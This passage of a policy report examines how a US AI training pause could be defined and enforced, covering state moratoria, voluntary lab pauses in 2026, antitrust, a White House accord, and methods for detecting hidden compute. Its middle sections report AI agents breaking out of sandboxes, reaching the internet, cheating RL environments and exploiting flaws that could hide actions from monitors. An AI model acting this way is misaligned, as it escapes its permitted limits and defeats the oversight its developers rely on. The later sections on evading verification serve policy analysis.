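| 25 megawatts | Many of the November ballot measures | 12,500 |
| 50 megawatts | Hochul's order | 25,000 |
| 750 megawatts | The Chatham County project | 375,000 |

A data center just under New York's 50-megawatt limit could therefore hold enough chips for a training run at the low end of Barnett's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though probably not for the largest runs. A developer could also rent chips at several smaller sites in different counties, though training would be slower. Voters who chose a 25-megawatt cap to protect the local grid had no reason to prevent developers from splitting runs this way. Critics cited by National Law Review question whether the caps have a clear technical basis even for electricity.

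New York's exemptions also suggest more concern about household bills than about dangerous models. A state trying to limit bills might reasonably exempt a university project it wanted to support. It would not automatically exempt research computing if it were worried about dangerous models, because researchers could be developing those models.

Local moratoria avoid the hardest parts of enforcing a training pause, since officials only have to withhold a permit for a visible building. But a developer can comply with a local moratorium by moving to another county, where its chips can train the same model.

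The halts are better evidence of public support, though much of that support depends on utility bills and local conditions. In a poll reported by KLCC, nearly 75 percent of Oregon voters opposed tax breaks to attract data centers, but only 36 percent favored a moratorium. New York voters backed Hochul's pause by 2 to 1 in August, but in October just 2 percent of likely voters called AI data centers the most important issue in the governor's race. The new federal law is supposed to stop data centers from raising other customers' bills. If it works, some people who voted for limits in November may lose interest in a national halt, and those who fear the models themselves will have to argue for one on grounds other than utility bills.

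## What the laboratories' own pauses in 2026 show

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their AI training, although no law required it. These pauses are the best evidence so far of what a training pause involves inside a company, but most of the details come from the companies themselves.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and the incident prompted the AI Kill Switch Act. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

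The public heard about the resulting pause four weeks later, on 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped several activities:

- It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access.
- For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for deployment. RL is a stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results.
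- It held back its largest planned RL run for longer.

OpenAI's second reason for caution was its conclusion on 7 August that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

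Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. Staff reviewed the paused research jobs one by one and restarted some under tighter controls. Even so, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to the technology news site Forkast.

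OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The company wrote the requirements, decided when its work met them, and designed the tests that it cited as evidence of progress. In one test, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into bait systems outside its task 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

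The new safeguards were expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running them.

### The September pause

About three weeks after the restart, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

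OpenAI then stopped more than it had in July. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that on 1 October it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" (inference means running a finished or partly trained model). The word "internal" suggests that customers kept their access throughout.

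During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It didn't announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders can evidently find problems that the company has missed, but this report came three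 weeks after training had resumed, too late to help the public judge whether the restart was safe.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was a pause in release rather than in training.

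### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were taking cyber evaluations, which test hacking ability, and an outside contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own.

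Anthropic also stopped using "higher-risk" RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and the software that scores the model's attempts. By 31 August, when Anthropic published the post, the cyber evaluations and most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring software. Like OpenAI, Anthropic decided for itself what could restart. It planned to have METR review the incidents, but not approve the restart.

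*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's RL pause seems smaller than OpenAI's and that the company says relatively little about it. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But Anthropic's own pause had almost certainly begun by then, because it lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August.

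The August post also describes how Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments in April for about a month. Its staff had been producing environments faster than they could check them. They found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In February the company had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of such cheating, and resumed from an earlier saved copy.

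Developers can stop a training run and continue it later from a saved copy, so a legal order to halt would delay them and leave chips idle but wouldn't have to destroy the work already done.

### What a regulator would have to define

| Pause | What stopped | Length | When the company told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July–August** | RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Afterward |
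| **OpenAI, largest run** | One planned RL run | Until 28 August | While it was on hold |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Within a week; the restart, three weeks late |
| **Anthropic, cyber evaluations** | Outside tests of unreleased models; briefly, its own | Over by 31 August | Afterward |
| **Anthropic, RL environments** | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | When most had resumed |

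A law that told developers to "stop training" would leave unclear which activities had to stop. Both companies' pauses focused on RL and on models that could use tools, because those activities had caused the trouble. Neither company reported a separate halt to pre-training. A regulator worried about increasingly capable models would want to cover pre-training, while one worried about another break-in might reasonably exempt it and stop certain evaluations instead.

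The companies also chose the terms that limit each pause, such as "higher-risk" and "intended for deployment". If a law used "intended for deployment", a developer could keep training a model by calling it a research project. OpenAI requires its new monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model "of Sol capability or higher". That threshold makes sense inside OpenAI, but a regulator would need a common test to apply it to Google or Meta.

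Inspectors would also depend on the judgment of people inside the company. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about RL environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. An outside inspector who saw only the reviewers' conclusions would have missed the problem too.

Late disclosure would be the easiest weakness to fix. Congress could require developers to notify a regulator within a day of stopping a large run for safety reasons, and again before restarting it. Each notice would give officials a dated statement to check, and a company that lied would risk a penalty, though the notice wouldn't prove that the run had stopped.

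All of these pauses were short, and each company expected to resume once it had repaired its own systems. The pauses are good evidence that a developer can halt selected work quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether it would accept a pause of a year or more that continued after its repairs were finished.

### Why companies find it hard to pause together

A company that stops alone may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that continues. The table uses invented figures for two companies, A and B, competing for $10 billion in profit from the next generation of models. They split the profit equally if they make the same choice, but a company that continues alone takes $8 billion. Each company that continues also adds to the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, costing A and B an expected $2 billion each.

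| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: $5 billion; B: $5 billion | A: $0; B: $6 billion |
| **A continues** | A: $6 billion; B: $0 | A: $1 billion; B: $1 billion |

Whatever B does, A makes $1 billion more by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and make $1 billion each, when they could have made $5 billion each if both had paused. A penalty of more than $1 billion for continuing would change the result, if someone could detect a breach.

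Anthropic has openly made a similar calculation. It once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Yet each company did stop some work on its own last summer. One likely reason is that the harm from another break-in would have fallen mainly on the company whose model was responsible. If each company in the example bore the whole $4 billion cost of the risk it created, A would pause whatever B did. By pausing, A would make $5 billion instead of $4 billion if B paused, and $2 billion instead of $1 billion if B continued.

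This is an argument for making developers liable for what their models do, as the SAFE AI Act would. Liability works less well for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns. It also does little about risks that a company doesn't believe in.

### Antitrust law

Competitors can't simply sign a contract to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that break it can face criminal fines and lawsuits for three times the damage they caused. An agreement among leading developers to train no new models for six months would restrict what their customers could buy.

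A concern for safety might not protect the laboratories under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition, so the engineers couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition was harmful. The government has also challenged an alleged agreement to delay a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting that they had.

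Developers have more room to share information about security flaws or agree on testing methods, because courts weigh the benefits of that cooperation against any harm to competition. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down. The Supreme Court protected joint lobbying in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). This makes a letter to the government, such as "Pacing the Frontier", much safer than a private agreement to do what the letter recommends.

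A pause ordered by Congress would not need such an agreement, and the Defense Production Act might protect a voluntary one. Anthropic seems aware of the problem. In its August post, it calls for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" and says that this would need both government and industry.

### Amodei's September proposal

On 12 September, Amodei set out a plan in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes three steps:

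1. Developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies.
2. The industry would coordinate the pace of progress.
3. Governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The plan does not propose a general pause, which Amodei has since called infeasible and undesirable, though Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from Russian state media, calls the plan a global slowdown.

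The first step is the most practical. It doesn't require rivals to agree on anything, and evaluators inside the company could have seen in July which training had stopped and whether it restarted before the repairs were complete. But a company that invites evaluators in can also limit what they see or ask them to leave. Evaluators would need legal rights of access and permission to report to a regulator to be a dependable check on a pause.

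Antitrust law and the incentives described above are obstacles to the second step. The third step is further off because Trump argues that the United States can't let China take the lead, which makes him unlikely to negotiate a slowdown.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The summer's events partly support him, since OpenAI and Anthropic also paused without an industry agreement. But both did so only after their models had entered other organizations' systems. Leaving each company to decide for itself is a poor safeguard against an irreversible accident.

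Other critics suspect that leading developers want rules that would keep competitors out. In October 2025, before Amodei's essay, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture" strategy based on fear. The concern is reasonable, because large companies can absorb costs that small ones can't. When Anthropic strengthened its security in the spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more people than many start-ups employ.

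How much a pacing rule would protect the leaders depends on its design. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not affect most start-ups, and might let them catch up while the leaders waited. A license that every developer needed, with fixed costs and a long queue, would do much more to keep newcomers out. The suspicion that a rule would serve the leaders doesn't show that the danger is invented, since a company can profit from a rule that the public needs.

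### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has told federal agencies to call AI in general "super intelligence".) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight that each company training or deploying frontier models should have: internal controls over the models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

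None of the layers requires a company to stop training if the auditor finds a serious fault. The accord calls for companies to fix the problems they identify, according to text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could fix them while it continued training.

Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports two deadlines:

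- **31 December 2026:** form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for controls that monitor how models behave.
- **31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

A company that misses the December deadline will face no penalty under the accord. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring a firm of its choice to do a fairly undemanding review.

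The administration could still pressure a company that ignored the accord, for example by criticizing it publicly or buying less from it. It could also try another export control order like the one it sent Anthropic in June, but a broken promise to hire an auditor would be a weak legal basis for one. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. That power might apply to a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but probably not to one that openly admitted it was late in hiring one.

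The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created on 4 October, is now responsible for federal AI policy. It is headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton had already rejected a pause on more advanced models, arguing that the United States would be unwise to step back while other countries continued, according to Asianet Newsable. He also says existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI.

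Clayton seems willing to go beyond voluntary promises on disclosure. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the task force is considering whether to require developers to report incidents. One reason is that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing between May and August. Officials would learn from mandatory reports about the events that lead companies to pause, though not necessarily about the pauses themselves.

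The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due about 1 February 2027, a day after the companies are supposed to have their minimum standards in place. Clayton will therefore have to recommend whether to make any of this compulsory before anyone can tell how well the voluntary version works.

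## Whether breaches could be detected

Most research on detecting secret AI development is about how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty. It assumes that the violator is a government with spies, a secret budget and control of its own police. American companies would find it harder to hide violations of a national pause, because they need permits and loans, must answer subpoenas, and have employees who can quit and talk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect many of the same methods to work on companies, but leave a proper study of the domestic case to later research.

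Inspectors would find it easiest to detect new buildings, harder to keep track of electricity and chips, and hardest to tell what the chips are computing.

### Buildings and cooling equipment

Satellite photographs taken over several months show a data center going up, from cleared ground to foundations, a roof and cooling equipment. The cooling equipment best distinguishes it from a warehouse, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a data center needs rows of fans, chillers or cooling towers to remove it.

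*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers often use as a unit of compute. The Moratorium Act's hardware test starts at 20 megawatts, so satellites should be able to detect the new buildings it covers.

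The research group Epoch AI looks for AI data centers by finding likely sites in public sources, then checking them against permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has located data centers holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 percent. The share is low partly because Epoch looked only for large sites and couldn't demand records. Federal inspectors could order companies to hand over building plans and could visit the sites.

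A determined cheat could hide a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers how someone might hide 100,000 H100 chips. Putting them under the sea is possible but very hard, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. A mine would make repairs easier. The simplest disguise is an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention. But an American company that tried this would have to deceive its builders, lenders, insurers and local electric utility, or persuade all of them to keep quiet.

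### Electricity

A 20-megawatt data center uses about as much electricity as 16,000 American homes. The owner has to ask the local utility for a connection, often years ahead, and the utility may need to build a substation. Some states already have separate rules for customers this large. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 makes developments that use more than 20 megawatts pay their share of grid costs. A bill the House passed this year would set a similar requirement starting at 100 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *House passes act to make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades*. Inspectors could probably use Oregon's billing records to list most of the state's sites above the Moratorium Act's limit.

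Meters can register very small changes in electricity use, but their readings don't show whether a 5-megawatt site is a data center or a factory. Inspectors could therefore use electricity records to find most large data centers, but they would have a long list of smaller sites to check.

A company can avoid the utility by generating its own power, but generators need fuel and usually an air pollution permit, and their hot exhaust shows up in infrared images. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published thermal images of xAI's data center in Memphis, taken from a hired aircraft as part of a local campaign. They showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said only 15 were running.

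Satellites and power meters would miss most chip upgrades. By Nvidia's specifications, an owner could roughly triple a site's compute without using more power by replacing A100 chips, Nvidia's leading model in 2020, with Blackwell chips. The Moratorium Act appears to ban such upgrades, but to find them inspectors would need to see delivery records and go inside the building.

### Chip sales and locations

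Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Very few companies make the parts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten credit earlier work by Shavit (2023), Sastry and colleagues (2024) and others for the idea of following each chip from the factory to the data center.

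A chip registry would give each chip a unique identifier and require its owner to report every sale or move. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) would allow the best chips only in factories, data centers, storage, disposal sites, or time-limited transit. Inspectors would compare the chips in a building with the registry, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes. A registry could in principle reveal a single missing chip, but chips break and records contain mistakes, so the 2023 proposal aims only to detect large numbers of missing chips.

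Epoch's work suggests that a registry would start with the owners of most chips already known. Using public information, Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. If someone who wanted to hide chips held only a tenth of those, they could fill 33 data centers with 10,000 chips each.

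Smuggling shows how a registry could fail. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Such a wide range means officials did not know how many chips had gone missing.

Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places, since the delay limits how far away a chip can be. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds to get there and back, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. That would help to show that a chip had left the country, but it couldn't distinguish a data center in Ohio from one in Indiana. The method also relies on a secret key inside each chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could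 fake the chip's location, and they expect chips would need better security first. Meanwhile, inspectors could count the chips by hand and install cameras to check that nobody removed them.

### What the chips are computing

A training pause would let existing data centers keep running, so inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use of the same chips.

One method is compute accounting, in which a company records what its chips did and inspectors check whether the unaccounted chip time would be enough for an illegal training run. A data center with 50,000 recent chips provides 108 million chip-hours over 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take about 28 million chip-hours if the chips achieved 40 percent of their top speed. The company would therefore have to account for more than 80 million chip-hours to show that it couldn't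 have done such a run there.

Inspectors would also need to know that the records were true. One solution, which Koopmanschap and Barten trace to Shavit, is for the developer to save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training from the first copy with the same code and data, and checks that the result matches the next copy. If the records for 5 percent of the intervals are false, checking 100 intervals has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 1 percent are false, the chance falls to 63 percent.

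This check has practical problems. The same program can give slightly different results each time it runs, and a cheat could design code and data to pass the check. Rival countries would also need a data center that both trusted, so that neither could steal the other's models. A domestic regulator could avoid that need by running the checks on the company's premises, provided it trusted the machines there.

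Classifying work from the outside is less promising. Training and ordinary use consume power in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart expect the two to be hard to tell apart this way when a capable operator is trying to disguise its work. Classification would be easier if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what each kind of work looks like on that company's machines.

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data while training a model, but much less while answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The groups could still run a chatbot but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. This is probably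 the best option for a long pause because it would be hard to undo secretly. However, it would require physical work at every large data center and might not stop post-training that needs less communication.

More advanced devices could watch chips automatically. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But according to Barnett, monitoring devices were still no further than prototypes in 2026. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology in or beside the chips, and people could probably get around these until researchers solve several hard problems. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and governments could start those with much less preparation.

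A law could also put the burden of proof on the company. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), if inspectors can't establish that chips are doing permitted work, the owner must switch them off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. Inspectors can check whether chips are off far more reliably than they can check the software running on them. But this rule would also shut down harmless services, so Congress might hesitate to apply it to large cloud companies.

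### How much training fits under 20 megawatts

The Moratorium Act's hardware test would not cover a new data center that used exactly 20 megawatts. The table shows estimates of how much training such a site could do in 90 days. The power figure for the H100 comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the chip speeds are based on Nvidia's specifications for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The estimates assume that chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed, which is typical of well-run training.

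| | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| **Power per chip, including server and cooling** | 1 kilowatt | 2 kilowatts |
| **Chips in 20 megawatts** | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| **Top speed per chip, in operations per second** | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| **Total operations in 90 days** | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |

For the Blackwell chips, the calculation is 10,000 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds. The H100 total is a little high, because Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts before cooling. But developers can train with 8-bit arithmetic, which could roughly double either total.

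Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. In 90 days, a site just under the 20-megawatt limit could do three or four times as much training as GPT-4 took, but it would need 19 to 24 months to match Grok 4. The limit would keep new sites from doing the largest training runs quickly, while leaving plenty of room for smaller models and post-training.

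The limit also has a gap above 20 megawatts. A very large site could avoid the hardware test's other triggers (liquid cooling and racks of 20 kilowatts or more) if the owner put only one air-cooled H100 server in each rack. Avoiding the law this way would be expensive, because it would waste space, slow the network and rule out Blackwell systems of the kind in the table, which need liquid cooling.

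The Act's other test, use for AI "at scale", would probably cover both sites, since it is hard to argue that 10,000 chips training a model larger than GPT-4 fall short of that. But this test would be harder to enforce than the power limit. An inspector can prove a breach of the power limit with an electrical plan, but proving use at scale requires evidence of what the chips are computing, or will compute once the building is finished. The Energy Department could subpoena leases and chip orders, which would often reveal the purpose. Congress could make this unnecessary by adding a limit on the number of AI chips at a site.

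### Training one model at several sites

A developer could also divide a large training run among small data centers with about 5,000 chips each, Scher and Thiergart warn. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and each might be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

Training a model across several data centers already works to some extent. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model this way, using its own fast network. Researchers at Google DeepMind also described a method called DiLoCo that needs much less communication, because groups of chips train separate copies of a model and combine the results only occasionally. In a test with eight groups and a small language model, DiLoCo worked as well as ordinary training while the groups exchanged 500 times less data.

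In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1 on computers on three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of the time computing rather than waiting for data, and 96 percent when all were in the United States. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives an estimate of 6 × 10²² operations for the training. That is about a thousandth of what the 20-megawatt site could do in 90 days. INTELLECT-1 shows that training over the ordinary internet is practical, but not that anyone could secretly train a frontier model that way.

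Some researchers think training split across small sites would remain detectable because the developer would still have to buy just as many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring registered chips still works when sites are small, because each chip is monitored individually. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must look for large, scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centers. The argument is a good one for a country with a complete chip registry, but the United States doesn't have one, so splitting a run would give a cheating developer a real advantage in the first months of a pause.

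The Moratorium Act counts connected sites under common control as one data center, so a regulator might argue that a fiber-optic cable connects two sites in different counties. But a judge would probably read "connected" as physically joined, since it follows "contiguous" and "adjacent" in the text. Congress could settle the question by counting together all the sites a company can use for one training run.

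### Existing chips, foreign data centers and better methods

A registry that began with new chips would miss the 20 million already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that owners declare their existing chips when an agreement starts. Inspectors would then look only for undeclared chips. Most American owners would probably comply, because their sales records and accounts would expose a large omission.

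A developer could also rent compute abroad. American satellites and meters would show nothing unusual, and the Moratorium Act's export ban covers hardware, not rented access to it. A training pause could forbid American companies to train large models anywhere, and officials could look for payments to foreign cloud companies. However, officials would have little power over a foreign developer. Of the eight international plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two would make cloud companies check who their customers are, and only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

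Better training methods would also make illegal sites harder to find. Suppose training a dangerous model now takes a 100-megawatt data center. If compute requirements fell by Barnett's factor of 3 to 60 a year, developers could train it in the same time with 10 megawatts after 7 to 25 months. Satellites might then miss the site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centers to reach its "enforcement breaking point", the point at which a method stops working, before chip tracking does.

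### Whistleblowers and inspectors

Employees may be the best source of evidence about training, because they know what a run is for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple, familiar and ready to use, but say the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

An illegal run is much more likely to be reported if more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, regardless of what the others do. The chance of at least one report is then 18 percent with 20 people and 87 percent with 200. Real employees influence one another, and a company could choose people who agreed with it, so the true chances might be much lower. They might also be higher if the law paid people for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent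 of the money it collects in large cases. The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause on whistleblowers.

Inspectors would still have to confirm what employees reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company that received an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and operating data and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then have to check that it had, through an audit, a site visit or the system's own data. The same sequence would suit a training pause, because saved data would let inspectors see what a company had done before they arrived.

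The FRONTIER Act relies more on private auditors. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether these auditors were independent of the AI industry. This is a sensible precaution, since an auditor that depends on a few rich clients has a reason not to offend them.

The number of inspectors needed would depend on how closely they watched. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. Stationing two at each of 100 large AI data centers would take 200 people. Keeping two on duty at each site at all hours would take about 1,000, because filling one position around the clock takes roughly five full-time employees. Construction inspectors could each cover more sites. If each two-person team made 100 visits a year, 40 teams could visit 1,000 sites every three months.

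Those are small numbers for a federal agency. Finding people who can understand a developer's training records might be harder, since AI companies pay them far more than the government does. But only a handful of companies train the largest models, so an agency might need only 50 or 100 of these specialists at first.

### How large a fine would need to be

A company that cares only about money will break the law if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay in fines. Its expected profit from a breach is G − p × F × D, where G is the gain, p is the chance that officials catch and fine it, F is the daily fine and D is the number of days fined.

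The table applies this to an illegal 90-day training run. The first row uses the FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million a day for a single violation. The other two rows use the AI Kill Switch Act's fines for ordinary violations and for defying an emergency order. Neither bill would order a general training pause, but their fines are a useful guide to scale.

| Daily fine | Fine for 90 days | Expected cost with a 10% chance of being caught | With a 50% chance | With a 90% chance |
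|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 million** | $90 million | $9 million | $45 million | $81 million |
| **$2 million** | $180 million | $18 million | $90 million | $162 million |
| **$20 million** | $1.8 billion | $180 million | $900 million | $1.62 billion |

If the new model would earn the company an extra $1 billion, neither of the smaller fines would deter it, even if the company was certain to be caught. The $20 million daily fine would deter it only if the chance of being caught was above 56 percent. If the model would earn an extra $5 billion, no fine in the table would be enough. With a 50 percent chance of being caught, the daily fine would have to exceed $111 million.

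The actual fines could also be smaller, because the amounts in the Kill Switch Act are maximums and officials would have to hold a hearing and consider whether the company had acted in good faith. But companies care about their reputations, and their executives may fear prosecution more than a fine that shareholders will pay.

Daily fines would also be small if officials discovered the run early. A company caught on the tenth day would owe at most $200 million, and it would lose the model only if the law made it stop. Congress could deter companies more by banning the use or sale of any model trained during a pause. The ban would remove most of the gain, so the fine could be smaller. Officials could enforce the ban on sales fairly easily but would struggle to find a copy that the company used in secret.

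### Which breaches officials would probably catch

Officials would almost certainly discover a new data center well above 20 megawatts before it was finished, because neighbors, builders and utilities would know about it. They would be less likely to discover upgrades to existing data centers unless chip sellers had to report deliveries. The Moratorium Act sets no fines, which is a bigger problem than detection.

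A secret frontier training run at a major American developer would involve many employees and tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. With protected whistleblowers, sworn statements and access to records, officials would have a good chance of learning about it, though perhaps only after it had ended. They would probably miss smaller runs and runs in foreign data centers. A pause of a few months could work even if officials missed some runs. A pause of several years would require a chip registry and a reliable way to check what the chips were doing, and neither exists yet on the necessary scale.

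**Release.** Customers and rivals would notice a public release within hours, and an official could confirm it by opening an account. A new model released under an old name would be harder to notice. Officials could compare its answers with those of the approved model, but routine updates change answers too. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger check, in which a protected part of the chip confirms that the weights in use are the ones evaluators tested. They doubt that existing chips could resist a hostile government, though the chips may be secure enough for a domestic regulator. If the order also banned internal use, officials would again have to rely mainly on employees and company records.

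## How much time a construction pause would buy

The time a construction pause buys depends on how far developers could keep improving their models with the chips they already have.

### What drives progress

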